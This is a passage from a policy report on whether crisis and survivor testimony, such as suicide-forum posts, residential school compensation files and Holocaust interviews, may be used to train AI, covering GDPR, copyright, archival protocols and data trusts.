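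These rates do not transfer directly to a support forum, because scientists publish and most people in crisis have no comparable public record. But forum members are exposed in another way, because they write a lot under one username. Lermen and Carlini (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified users of the technology forum Hacker News "at high precision" from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and tested whether a model could match the halves. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) gave an agent anonymised search histories that the internet company AOL had released years earlier, and the agent linked some of them to real people. Identifying the person behind a history also connects them to its searches about illness and family crises.

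Better redaction would reduce the risk, but *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that software still misses identifiers in clinical notes, as do the reference annotations researchers use to grade the software. A holder who follows Safe Harbor may therefore meet its legal duty and still expose someone.

### If she lives in the European Union or Britain

Suppose the woman lives in Dublin instead. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that process data to offer services to people in the EU or to monitor their behaviour there. Unlike HIPAA, it protects health information no matter who holds it, so Reddit and a chatbot company have duties much like a clinic's.

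Privacy law can still apply to her post even though she used a username. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, treats people as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public comment, gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The board also counts friends and relatives among the people who might recognise someone, which would include the woman's sister.

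The draft does give holders some leeway, because the same text can be personal data for a forum that knows members' email addresses and anonymous for an independent developer with no realistic way to identify those members. But if some people in the developer's dataset remain identifiable and the developer doesn't separate their records, the GDPR applies to the whole set.

#### What the developer must show

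A developer needs a legal basis for using a teller's post. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private organisations that collect training data from other people's websites. The board thinks such developers will rarely be able to rely on consent, because they have no relationship with the people who wrote the text. Posting publicly is not consent to scraping.

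Most developers will claim a "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. The interest must be lawful and real, and the board accepts building a conversational assistant as an example. The developer must need the personal data, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative. Finally, the person's interests must not outweigh the developer's. The open page would count in the developer's favour, since she could expect strangers to read it, but the subject of the post would count against the developer. As one safeguard, the board suggests leaving out websites whose subject matter makes scraping especially intrusive, but a developer who chose r/SuicideWatch for its subject cannot do this.

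Health data belongs to a "special category" that organisations may not use without a further exception. The EDPB is willing to consider some leeway for sensitive data that a developer collects despite trying to avoid it. A company that crawls much of the web and picks up a few posts about suicide might qualify. A company that copied Kim and colleagues' method would not, because the method deliberately collects such posts.

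That leaves three main exceptions. One is explicit consent, which the developer would have to ask for. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public". The EU's highest court has held that this requires a clear choice to make the information available to everyone, and it is uncertain whether someone who posted under a pseudonym during a crisis made that choice. The exception doesn't cover what she wrote about other people's health.

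The third is research, which the GDPR generally treats as compatible with the purpose for which people first gave their data. It also permits the use of health data for research where EU or national law provides safeguards. A university study like LLUMI has a good claim to this treatment, stronger than that of a company tuning a product. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on research in April 2026, according to *EDPB brings clarity to data processing for scientific research* (2026), from Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 expressly includes commercial work in its definition of scientific research. A company there still needs a public interest justification to use health data under the research condition.

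#### What she can demand

The developer normally has to tell people that it is using their data. In one EDPB example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on recent discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, should contact each of them. In another, a developer who collects a huge volume of posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, can publish a notice on its own website. The woman would probably get only the website notice, on a site she has no reason to visit.

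A teller who learns that a developer is using her post to train a model can object under the GDPR. A developer relying on legitimate interest must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. She can also ask for erasure, for instance when her objection succeeds or the developer had no right to the data. A researcher can refuse if deletion would seriously impair the study. The GDPR does not require developers to gather extra information just to identify her, so she may have to prove that the post is hers, which would reveal to the company that she wrote it.

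Britain offers much the same rights. In both places they are most useful before training.

### When the model itself contains personal data

What a teller can demand after training depends on whether the law treats the model's weights as personal data. The EDPB (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that regulators should judge each case separately. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary questions, using means reasonably likely to be used.

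If the fine-tuned model repeats three sentences from her post when someone describes a similar night, it probably contains her personal data, and she can make demands about the model as well as the dataset. If it has only become slightly more likely to mention being with a sister, it may be anonymous with respect to her, and her rights then cover only the training file. This makes sense as privacy law, because nobody can learn anything about her from the second model. But a developer who prevents memorisation well can keep everything useful in her testimony without owing her anything.

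Unlawful training does not necessarily make the finished model unlawful. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB thinks the GDPR would not apply to its later operation. If it is not, regulators can order remedies up to deleting the model. Testimony mostly contains special category data, which the EDPB's opinion does not cover, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

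### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus, which included a narrower definition of personal data. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, rejected that definition. It would have helped developers argue that pseudonymous posts fall outside the law.

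Other parts of their position favour developers. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that a new article would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data for AI, leaving people to object afterwards. Noyb strongly opposes the change, and governments say they have kept appropriate safeguards. Still, a presumption would remove much of the balancing of interests that currently gives the woman's circumstances some weight.

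The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states also support an exception for sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards, and a definition of scientific research based on general principles. The Commission designed its original exception for sensitive data that remains in a dataset despite efforts to keep it out. If that limit stays in place, a developer who wants to train on posts about suicide would still need another justification.

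The omnibus is not yet law. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, and in mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org was still covering the omnibus as a proposal in its *Digitaler Omnibus* series. The existing GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text.

### What copyright adds

The woman owns the copyright in her post from the moment she writes it, provided it is more than a stock phrase. She owns it even if nobody can identify her. The right lasts for 70 years after her death, so her sister might inherit it, whereas the GDPR does not protect the dead. But copyright covers only her wording, so anyone may use the facts of that night or turn what helped her into a general rule for a chatbot's prompt.

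Her agreement with Reddit removes much of her remaining control, because a developer who pays Reddit has permission to copy her post. She could still object if a developer took it without a licence, but in the United States she would normally have to register the copyright before suing, which very few people do for a forum post.

She would then face the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books could be fair use. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup accepted training on books as fair use but not keeping a library of pirated copies, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but suggested that authors might win other cases by showing that AI-written works would flood their market. Neither judge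 counted lost fees for AI training licences as a relevant harm. The woman would also struggle to claim lost sales, as a novelist could, because she never meant to sell anything.

Reddit cannot easily enforce her copyright for her, because it has only a non-exclusive licence. X, formerly Twitter, sued the data company Bright Data for scraping users' posts. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that X could not use state law to control the copying of those posts, because federal copyright law leaves that control to the users. If other courts agree, platforms may have no right to sue over copied posts, which would leave lawsuits to users, who can rarely afford them.

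Instead of fair use, European law has specific exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. For scientific research, research organisations in the EU may copy works they can lawfully access, and authors cannot opt out. Commercial developers may also copy such works unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online material must be done in a form that software can read. In practice, the website's operator controls the settings for this. The woman could write "no AI training" under her post, but a crawler might not recognise it. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

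Interviews differ because the speaker may have signed the copyright away. Under British law, people generally own the copyright in their spoken words once someone records them, and Healthtalk's interviewees assigned theirs to the University of Oxford. That could help them, since a university can afford a lawyer, but the university decides whether to sue.

Courts have also disagreed about whether a model contains a copy of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London decided that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. Neither decision would help someone whose post influenced a model without being stored in it word for word.

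### Claims that belong to nobody

Privacy law protects people who can be identified, and copyright protects whoever owns a particular text. What a developer most wants from r/SuicideWatch is the way members talk to someone in crisis, which thousands of them worked out together over the years. Neither law protects that shared way of talking.

In an example from the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines, a bank learns from an anonymous dataset that people with certain attributes often fail to repay loans, then uses this pattern against a new applicant. The dataset can remain anonymous because the pattern describes a population, not the applicant. The same would hold if an insurer screened applicants with a pattern learned from anonymised forum posts. An applicant flagged this way would have rights over the prediction about her, but the forum's members would have no rights over the pattern used to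 make it.

Group litigation does not give a community rights of its own. American class actions and European representative actions combine many people's claims, and the GDPR allows organisations to act for individuals, but each claim still rests on individual rights. Even if every member of r/SuicideWatch objected to a use that exposed nobody and reproduced no one's words, the moderators would have no claim to bring on the community's behalf.

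## Archives that hold survivor testimony

An archive can refuse a use that the law would allow, so its rules sometimes protect survivors better than their legal rights do. The strength of that protection depends on what the archive promised when it collected the testimony, and on how it handles testimony from people who never respond when it asks again for their consent. Both issues were central to Canada's dispute over its residential school records.

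### Canada's residential school claims

From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools, which churches ran and the government paid for. Thousands suffered physical, emotional or sexual abuse there. In 2006, a settlement of survivors' lawsuits set up the Independent Assessment Process to compensate people for the most serious abuse, and more than 38,000 applied.

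Each applicant wrote a first-person account of what had happened. The journalist Connie Walker reports that applicants also had to name their abusers, and that the form stated they might not get a hearing otherwise (2026, *Who is protected by the destruction of Indian Residential School records?*). If a claim did not settle early, an adjudicator questioned the survivor in private. One survivor's hearing lasted more than eight hours. Everyone present signed a confidentiality agreement, and the website stated that "what is said at the hearing stays private".

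By 2014 the parties to the settlement were in court over the files. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the same settlement had created to record the history of the schools, wanted them to go to the national archives. The federal government and the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which keeps the commission's records, agreed. The centre argued that nobody could know how much the files might matter to later generations while the pain was still fresh. The chief adjudicator, the Assembly of First Nations, several Catholic organisations and a group of claimants' lawyers wanted the files destroyed after a period in which survivors could save their own. Some of the Catholic organisations also argued that saving a file should require their consent as well as the survivor's, but Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected this.

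In *Canada (P.G.) c. Fontaine* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the destruction of the records. It accepted that claimants and alleged abusers had both relied on the promise of confidentiality, and that the process could not have worked without it. The national archives could not have kept that promise, because federal privacy protection ends 20 years after a person's death and allows some disclosure for research before then. "It is not for this Court to conscript the stories of survivors," the judges wrote. They acknowledged that some claimants had died before anyone offered them a choice about their records. But they thought it a "lesser injustice" to destroy records that some would have wanted kept than to disclose records that most had expected to stay private.

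A survivor can ask for a copy of her file, send the file to the national centre with or without redactions, or do both. If she does nothing, a private company will destroy the file on 19 September 2027, 15 years after the deadline for applications.

Mansbridge's *In Defence of Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* supports the ruling because it lets people who had no say over their own lives as children decide whether their files are kept. Preserving every file automatically would force some of them to share their stories. Mansbridge is answering Lev Marder, a university lecturer who thought the court had put legal precedent ahead of the interests of future generations. Walker's family illustrates those interests. Her late father never told his relatives which priest had abused him, but he probably had to name the man when he applied for compensation. Destroying such a file protects the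 abuser's privacy as well as the survivor's.

#### How few survivors have chosen

Only 109 survivors had preserved their records by 26 November 2026, according to *Feds launch new IAP notice program* (Walker, 2026). That is fewer than three in every thousand. The national centre had received fewer than 100 files, so some of the 109 may have asked only for a personal copy.

The number is poor evidence of what survivors want, because few of them heard about the choice directly. Walker (2026), in *Only 34 Survivors received letters about Residential School record destruction*, found that the organisers wrote only to the 34 who lived abroad. They sent no letters or emails within Canada because of privacy concerns. A psychologist had advised them to have someone explain the choice in person, because an official envelope with a form to sign could remind people of how officials had once pressed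 them to sign treaties. An early plan included more than 50 community gatherings with health workers present, but it was dropped because of concerns about confidentiality and cost. Instead, television and radio advertisements ran for four weeks in 2019, and 1,200 organisations received a USB stick and a DVD. The government announced a second campaign in November 2026, again without letters or meetings.

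Mansbridge considers it impractical to individually approach the 37,716 claimants who had applied by June 2014. This is hard to accept because the process had already dealt with each of them individually. Privacy is a better reason for caution, because a letter can reveal a claim to whoever opens it. *Clock ticks down on destruction of records documenting residential school abuses* (McLeod, 2026) reports that the artist Carey Newman hopes for legislation to preserve the records. A law that sealed them for several generations would keep the choice open longer, but many claimants would see it as a broken promise.

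#### The same story under another mandate

About a fifth as many survivors gave testimony to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, whose purpose was public education and a lasting historical record. In its *Statement on Survivor Testimony and Independent Assessment Process (IAP) Records*, the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation promises never to destroy the testimony it holds. It has more than 7,000 statements, most of them from the commission, and controls access under rules based on consent. If a survivor described the same abuse to both the commission and the IAP, the centre will keep her commission testimony indefinitely, but her IAP record will be destroyed next September unless she acts.

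The Canadian case was about purpose and default rules and did not involve AI. But the court's reasoning about purpose applies fairly easily to AI training, since testimony that someone gave in confidence to obtain compensation is no more available for training a chatbot than for a museum.

Archives need to choose defaults with more care, because some cannot be reversed. If an archive treats silence as a refusal of AI training, a survivor can still agree later, but if it treats silence as consent, she cannot remove her account from a finished model. Destroying testimony is just as final, so anyone who makes it the default has a strong duty to reach people first. In Canada, the organisers had 15 years, less the time spent in court, and did not manage to do so.

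### Holocaust survivors who answer questions on screen

Many Holocaust survivors gave testimony so that people would still hear it after they died. The USC Shoah Foundation, at the University of Southern California, has filmed some of them for Dimensions in Testimony, a project that lets museum visitors put questions to a survivor on a screen. Each survivor first answers hundreds of questions on camera over several days. When a visitor asks a question, software turns the speech into text, compares it with questions already linked to each answer, and plays the clip that fits best. If no clip fits well enough, it plays one in which the survivor asks for a different question.

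The developers train the matching software on example questions, but it can only select clips, so visitors hear only the survivor's own words. LLUMI, by contrast, generates new text from the posts it retrieves, and RecoveryTeller describes an invented recovery.

Matching can still mislead. A visitor who asks whether a survivor forgave the guards might hear her talk about forgiving her brother and take that as the answer. Staff can correct a bad match, though, and can withdraw a clip the same day. The method is also limited to what an interviewer thought to ask. This matters less in a museum than on a helpline, where someone may need a reply about a situation that no survivor discussed.

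Interviewees sign a release. The form on the foundation's website, *Release Agreement* (2012), predates ChatGPT by ten years, so nobody who signed it when it was new could have had such a chatbot in mind. When a release is that old, the archive has to decide whether its general wording covers training a model, and the survivor may no longer be alive to object.

The public has narrower rights under the USC Shoah Foundation's *Terms of Use* (2026), which allow personal, educational and non-commercial use of the online archive. People may not copy or download interviews, or make derivative works from them, without written permission, which the foundation can refuse for any reason. A company that wanted to fine-tune a model on the interviews would therefore need that permission, unless its copying counted as fair use. Even then, the terms require it to respect the privacy of the people in the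 interviews.

Survivors cannot enforce these terms themselves, because the terms are a contract between the university and the visitor and expressly exclude benefits to third parties. The foundation can also change the terms at any time by posting a new version.

### The University of Virginia's protocol

AI companies have begun asking research libraries for material that exists nowhere else. In the University of Virginia Library's *Joining Forces* (2026), the library's dean, Leo Lo, mentions unpublished letters, photographs and oral histories. Lo's rules for answering such requests, summarized as "No access without control", were published in January as *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026), and any archive can adopt them.

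The full rule sets two conditions for any model from which what it learned cannot later be removed. The developer must show in practice that it can trace the model's output to particular items in the archive and credit them. The archive must also keep a contractually enforceable right to stop further use. If either condition is not met, the archive refuses by default.

| Proposed use | Default answer | What the archive can do if it changes its mind |
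|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from texts the archive stores | Yes, after review | Remove the texts or shut the system down |
| A narrow model, trained only or mainly on named collections | Possible, case by case | Have the model destroyed |
| A general-purpose commercial model | No | Forbid new training runs and have its texts removed from search indexes |

The last column distinguishes two rights. Under the right to stop use, a partner that has received notice may not put the archive's material into new training runs or tests, and must remove it from any retrieval system. Under the right to decommission, the partner must also destroy a model it has already built. Lo seeks this second right mainly for narrow models, and concedes that no company is likely to destroy a large commercial model because one archive has withdrawn.

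Only some narrow models can meet the main rule's tracing requirement. A model that transcribes old recordings or helps readers search a collection can identify the item it is working on. A small model that writes supportive replies can no more trace a sentence to the story behind it than a large one can, so a strict reading of the rule excludes both. An archive might reasonably relax the requirement for a small model it can delete, but it should acknowledge the exception.

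#### What donors can sign

Lo supplies two sample clauses for a deed of gift, the contract under which someone gives papers or recordings to an archive. Under the standard clause, the donor lets the archive use the material in AI tools it controls, such as search and transcription. The archive promises not to authorise training of general-purpose models that fail the main rule, and any broader training needs a separate written agreement. The restrictive clause forbids all AI training and related computing without the donor's written consent, and rules out general-purpose models altogether.

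The clauses work best when the donor is also the speaker. Survivor testimony often reaches an archive through someone else, such as a charity that recorded 200 interviews and later closed. The charity is then the donor, and its signature could satisfy the clauses even if none of the 200 people had agreed. An archive of testimony should add a line requiring the speaker's consent.

Most deeds are older than these clauses and do not mention AI. The *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (Lo, 2026) advises archives to apply the restrictive defaults to such collections as policy, which requires no new consent because the archives are only declining to permit something. If an old deed allows "any educational purpose", a lawyer should review it before anyone treats it as permission to train AI. This is sensible, but a policy is weaker than a deed because a new director who needs money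 can change the policy without asking anybody who gave testimony.

### The Statement of Shared Practice

If one archive refuses an offer alone, a less careful archive may accept it. In March 2026, Lo and colleagues at other libraries therefore agreed on the University of Virginia Library's *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), which describes training a large general-purpose model as "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Archivists make an access decision when they let someone read a file, and a disposition decision when they decide what finally happens to it, such as whether to keep, transfer or destroy it.

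Allowing a model to train on testimony is only partly like disposing of the recording. The archive still has the recording and can lend it to other readers, but it has permanently given up the power to decide what the model does with the contents. For a survivor who agreed to be heard by students, that loss may matter more than where the recording is kept.

Institutions that sign make six commitments:

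- They classify each request as retrieval, fine-tuning, general training or evaluation, and make the requester say which it is.
- They negotiate payment for digitisation separately from AI training rights.
- They find out whether the system can trace its output to its sources, and whether they could remove their material.
- They prefer retrieval.
- They start from a presumption against broad commercial training where tracing and control are unrealistic.
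- They share information about the kinds of requests and terms they receive, leaving out prices.

A poor archive may benefit most from keeping digitisation and training rights in separate agreements. A company can offer to digitise decaying tapes free of charge in return for the right to train on them, and an archivist who fears losing the tapes will find that hard to refuse. With separate agreements, she at least has to ask what the training rights are worth.

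The statement runs for 12 months from 3 April 2026 and will lapse unless renewed. Signatories are to meet by February 2027 to decide whether to renew it. The University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* lists 12 founding signatories, all American university libraries, including Duke, Northwestern, Rice and Wisconsin–Madison. The *Statement of Shared Practice on AI Training Models and Archival Collections* from Washington University in St. Louis, also a signatory, gives the number as 11, perhaps because it leaves out Virginia as the coordinator. Some of these libraries hold oral histories, but none is mainly an archive of survivor testimony.

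The professional commitment that libraries sign binds them very lightly. It carries no penalties, a library can leave at any time by giving written notice, and each library may still approve any request it likes. It does not cover published books or agreements that a library made before signing, which could include older digitisation deals. It also does not bind developers or give survivors any right to complain if a library ignores it. Its main practical value is that an archivist who receives an offer can find out what companies have asked of other libraries.

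### A recovery archive receives an offer

Suppose the woman from r/SuicideWatch has recovered and recorded her story for a mental health charity, which keeps an archive of 600 such recordings. The form she signed in 2019 allows "education and research" and lets her withdraw at any time. A company now offers the charity enough money to run the archive for three years in exchange for permission to fine-tune a commercial support chatbot on the transcripts.

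Under Lo's toolkit, a request like this goes straight to the head of the institution and a lawyer, who first consider rights and ethics. The word "education" is too vague to settle the matter, but the promise about withdrawal is clear, and the charity could not keep it once the company had trained its model. The stories also include the names and illnesses of other people, such as her sister, which is another reason to hesitate. If the collection includes stories from Indigenous people or marginalised communities, the toolkit also refers reviewers to the CARE principles for Indigenous data. If community consultation is warranted, the charity must finish it first.

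Next, the charity classifies the request. The company may call its plan "customisation", so the toolkit provides five questions to determine whether the plan involves training. One is whether it would be technically impossible to remove the material after the project ends. If the answer to any of them is "yes" or "don't know", the request counts as training. The company then has to show which story a given reply came from. It can't, so the charity declines and invites a different proposal.

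Retrieval is the obvious option, because the chatbot could show passages in the speakers' own words and the charity could delete the woman's recording if she withdrew. But the protocol's citation rules, which suit a dead politician's letters, are a poor fit for these recordings. Each citation has to identify the exact item and, if possible, the moment in the recording, so a stranger who liked one sentence could follow it to her voice, her whole history and her sister. The protocol allows restricted items to carry a link that only staff can open, and the charity should use such links unless a speaker wants the public to find her.

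A system like this would also collect new testimony, because people in distress would type their own stories into it. Lo advises archives to keep restricted or sensitive content out of their logs unless a policy permits it and access is controlled. For a support service, the safest course is probably to record which story the system showed and discard what the person typed.

The company might instead propose a narrow model. It could train a small set of added weights on the 600 stories, as Kim and colleagues did for LLUMI, and keep them on the charity's machines, where the charity could delete them if it changed its mind. But the charity would have to waive the tracing requirement, and the charity, not the woman, would have the right to decommission the model. Retraining on 600 stories takes little compute, so the charity could promise every speaker that it will retrain twice a year and leave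 out anyone who has withdrawn. The protocol does not require this promise, and without it the woman's right to withdraw would protect her much less than the form suggested.

Money could also influence the charity's decision, because the person making it has to pay the staff. Crisis Text Line similarly stood to gain from Loris. Lo has reviewers ask, before approving a project, whether they could explain it clearly to donors and the public. The charity should also ask whether it could explain the deal clearly to the 600 speakers. If its director would dread describing it to them at a meeting, she should turn it down.

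### What refusal costs

Companies will build support chatbots whether or not archives help them. If the archives with the most careful accounts of recovery refuse, developers will use whatever they can copy from the web, and people in distress will talk to chatbots trained on that material. Refusal may also give an advantage to companies that never ask. In the online discussion *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (GLAM stands for galleries, libraries, archives and museums), a contributor whose institution publishes digitised Dutch newspapers describes signs that large commercial firms had crawled its copyrighted pages anyway. GPT-NL, a project to build a Dutch language model, asked what it could use and ended up with less material than those firms.

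That contributor still wants control. The institution's agreements allow it to put copyrighted material online for private use and research, and it fears losing those agreements if AI companies ignore the limits. Survivors could react similarly by refusing the next interview. Crawlers also cannot copy what an archive keeps off the open web, so an archive's refusal is effective for the most sensitive recordings.

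The objection also assumes that better testimony would make a better model. The r/Anxiety results give some reason to doubt that, and recovery stories told to an interviewer resemble replies to someone in crisis even less than forum comments do. A developer who mainly wants the knowledge in the stories can get much of it through retrieval.

The objection is strongest on behalf of speakers who would gladly let their stories be used for training, because an archive that refuses for everyone overrules them. Accepting for everyone would overrule the rest. Open Future's *Publishing cultural heritage data in the age of AI* proposes different levels of access for different uses, and a recovery archive could let each speaker choose a level. The charity would have to contact 600 people, in person or by phone where it can, and treat those who do not answer as having refused. If 150 agree to training,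 the company can decide whether that many stories are worth paying for.

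## Data trusts and other collective stewards

The charity in that example still decides alone whether to tell its 600 speakers about the company's offer. A data trust would give that decision to trustees, who manage data or rights over data under a legal duty to the people who contributed them. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), proposed that people set up such trusts themselves and choose among several with different aims. One might favour medical research, another seek the best price, and a third share almost nothing.

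### How a trust works

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands over an asset to trustees, who hold and manage it for beneficiaries. If a forum set up a data trust, its members would usually be both settlors and beneficiaries.

Lawyers disagree about whether data can be the asset in a trust. A legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that it can't, because data is not property in the sense trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the asset a trustee holds is a right. When a trust has a bank account, for example, the trustee holds a right to payment from the bank. Forum members could similarly place in trust their GDPR rights to see their data, move it elsewhere and have it erased, while their posts stayed on the forum's servers.

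The GDPR does not clearly let people hand over their rights of access, portability and erasure. It lets them appoint a non-profit body to bring complaints and court claims, but that provision does not mention these rights, and Delacroix and Lawrence thought new legislation would be necessary. An agent can often send a request in someone's name, and California's privacy law expressly allows this for deletion. But the agent needs each person's authority and cannot bargain with rights that still belong to them.

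Copyright may be the better asset for a trust to hold when testimony is written. Members can assign the copyright in their posts to trustees, who could then sue a developer for copying thousands of posts without permission. A platform with a non-exclusive licence generally can't sue, and a single member can rarely afford to. The assignment would not cancel a licence that members had already given, so a trust for r/SuicideWatch could not stop Reddit from licensing old posts.

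Trustees owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, which demands more than reasonable care. They may be paid for their work, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company cannot act as trustee for its own users' data while it must also make money from that data for shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. Crisis Text Line had a conflict of this kind because it owned part of the company that received its texters' data.

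If a member thinks the trustees have made a bad deal, she can ask them to account for it and then go to court. The burden is on the trustees to prove that they acted loyally, prudently and impartially. A judge can block the deal, replace the trustees or make them give up profits. But no judge can reliably remove testimony from a trained model, so the trust's founding document should require trustees to announce every training licence some weeks before it starts.

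Delacroix and Lawrence also suggest that someone could place her genetic data in trust for the benefit of her relatives, and that the same model might suit other data that concerns several people. A forum trust could likewise include people who appear in members' stories among its beneficiaries. The woman's sister would then have someone to complain to, even though she never opened an account.

### Cooperatives, contracts and data altruism

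People often call an arrangement a "data trust" when it is not a legal trust. The ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* acknowledges this confusion. The distinction matters most when a member objects to a decision.

| Type of steward | Who decides | What an unhappy member can do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal data trust | Trustees, who owe loyalty to beneficiaries | Ask a court to enforce the trust | Mostly proposals and pilots |
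| Data cooperative | Members and the board they elect | Vote against the board or leave | Legal in many countries under ordinary cooperative law |
| Contractual steward | Whoever the contract names | Sue for breach, if she is a party to the contract | Available now, with duties that vary by contract |
| EU data altruism organisation | A registered non-profit, within the purposes people consented to | Withdraw consent or complain to a national authority | Few registrations, and the rules may change |

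A cooperative gives members more say than a trust might, but a majority can outvote those with the most to lose. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, addressed this problem by letting people decide whether to share their health data with each study. The two forms can overlap. Delacroix and Lawrence would allow a trust to consult its members constantly, as a cooperative does, while its trustees keep their stricter duty.

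The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, treats data cooperatives and data altruism organisations differently. A cooperative can offer a "data intermediation service", which connects people with those who want to use their data. The provider may not use the data for its own purposes and must act in people's best interests when it helps them exercise their rights. A data altruism organisation collects data that people give for purposes of general interest, such as health research, without being paid more than their costs. A charity could register as one to share recovery stories with university researchers, but this arrangement would be poorly suited to selling licences to a chatbot company.

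The digital omnibus would also change these rules, moving them into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Intermediaries must currently notify the authorities before they operate. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the Commission would make registration voluntary and reserve the official EU label for those that register. The campaign network EDRi warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label could become nominal. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees produced a draft in June with new rules on intermediation. The present rules remain in force unless the omnibus becomes law.

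### What young people chose in MindKind

Between 2020 and 2022, the MindKind project tested what young people want from a steward. Wellcome funded it as a pilot for a global databank on anxiety and depression. Participants were aged 16 to 24 in the United Kingdom and 18 to 24 in India and South Africa. The researchers wanted to know who would share data and on what terms. The data came from a phone app, not forum posts, and according to the project's protocol, *MindKind*, the researchers did not intend to analyse it.

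Young people helped design the study. *An Application of Evidence‐Based Approaches to Engage Young People* records that each country's team employed a full-time young adviser and that all three advisers had full voting rights on the steering committee. Each country also had a panel of young people with experience of mental health difficulties. Connected by Data's *MindKind* describes a separate panel of 18 researchers from seven countries. The young people and the researchers disagreed most about who should control the data, how researchers should see it and what they could study, so the team built its experiment around those questions.

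Sieberts, Marten and colleagues (2023), in *Young people's data governance preferences for their mental health data*, report the results. The team randomly assigned everyone who created an account to one of four groups of equal size:

| Group | Who set the terms | How researchers could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each participant chose an option | Each participant chose an option |
| B | Researchers, with commercial use allowed | Download a copy |
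| C | Participants, by vote | Download a copy |
| D | Participants, by vote | Work on a secure server |

People in groups B, C and D saw only their own group's terms before deciding whether to enrol. In total, 3,575 people enrolled: 1,034 in India, 932 in South Africa and 1,609 in the UK. Another 3,164 eligible people created an account but did not enrol, so the enrolment rate among eligible people with an account was about 53 per cent.

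Around half of Group A chose the secure server over downloads or an artificial dataset that imitates the real one (56 per cent in India, 47 per cent in South Africa and 53 per cent in the UK). For control of the data, they could choose a vote of all participants, a volunteer panel or a paid professional panel. In South Africa, 54 per cent chose the professional panel. In India and the UK, the vote and the professional panel were about equally popular, and the volunteer panel came last. Participants who voted on terms mostly opposed for-profit use of their data and wanted companies to pay for access.

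These preferences did not clearly affect whether people joined. Sieberts and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in enrolment between groups B, C and D, even though group B's terms allowed the downloads and commercial use that most participants disliked when asked. Group D had slightly higher enrolment in the UK, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

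Pendse and colleagues drew on research in the same three countries to argue that young people would share data if they could govern its use. In MindKind, however, participants shared their data about as readily when they had no say in how it was used. Perhaps they cared more about helping research, did not study the terms, or assumed that every app works that way. A high enrolment rate is therefore very weak evidence that a holder's terms are fair. The experiment was limited to English speakers with Android phones, most of whom were recruited through social media advertisements, and nobody asked them about training a language model.

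In a second part of the project, 143 young people, about half of whom had also joined the app study, watched videos about the choices and then discussed the same questions in small online groups. Many wanted the "right people" to have access but doubted that anyone could reliably pick them. One South African participant worried that applicants would be given access because they knew someone on the board. *Preferences on Governance Models for Mental Health Data* (Burn, 2024) reports that British participants liked the idea of a vote by everyone but thought it was impractical and that a loud minority could take it over. They generally preferred a panel drawn from the community and considered a single data manager too risky. In the exit survey, 91 per cent of respondents across all three countries said they would contribute to a databank built to their group's specifications.

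Sieberts and colleagues conclude that young people are keen to share anonymised data for research and have strong views about how it should be governed. They recommend making secure servers easier to use, because the current ones require programming skills and a stable internet connection that researchers in poorer places may lack.

### Conditions that patients and the public set for companies

British patients and carers have since written detailed conditions for commercial use. *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research* (Jones, Barber and colleagues, 2026) contains guidelines from the Lived Experience Advisory Group at DATAMIND, a UK centre for mental health data research. The centre advertised nationally for people who had experienced mental illness themselves or through a relative or friend. It appointed 13, of whom 12 worked on the guidelines, and paid them for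 their time.

The group began in March 2022 with training about health data and heard from academics and companies. It then used a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel revises its views over several rounds until it agrees. In January 2023, members put their views into a short note, which the academic team expanded into a draft. The group revised the draft until April 2025. Members chose not to rank the guidelines, so that nobody could dismiss any ranked lower as less important.

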